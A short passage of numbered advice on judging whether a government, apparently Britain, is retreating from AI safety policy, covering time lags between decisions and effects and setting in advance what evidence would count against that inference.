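6. Allow for delay in both directions. Laws that apply in 2026 mostly reflect the politics of 2024, and a change of wording in 2025 may not reach a budget for another year or two. A table of actions should therefore give the date of each decision as well as the date it took effect.

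7. Decide in advance what would count against the inference. For the claim that Britain is retreating, a large cut to the institute's budget would be strong support, and a law requiring companies to submit models for testing would be strong evidence against it. Another declaration without the word "safety" would change the estimate very little.
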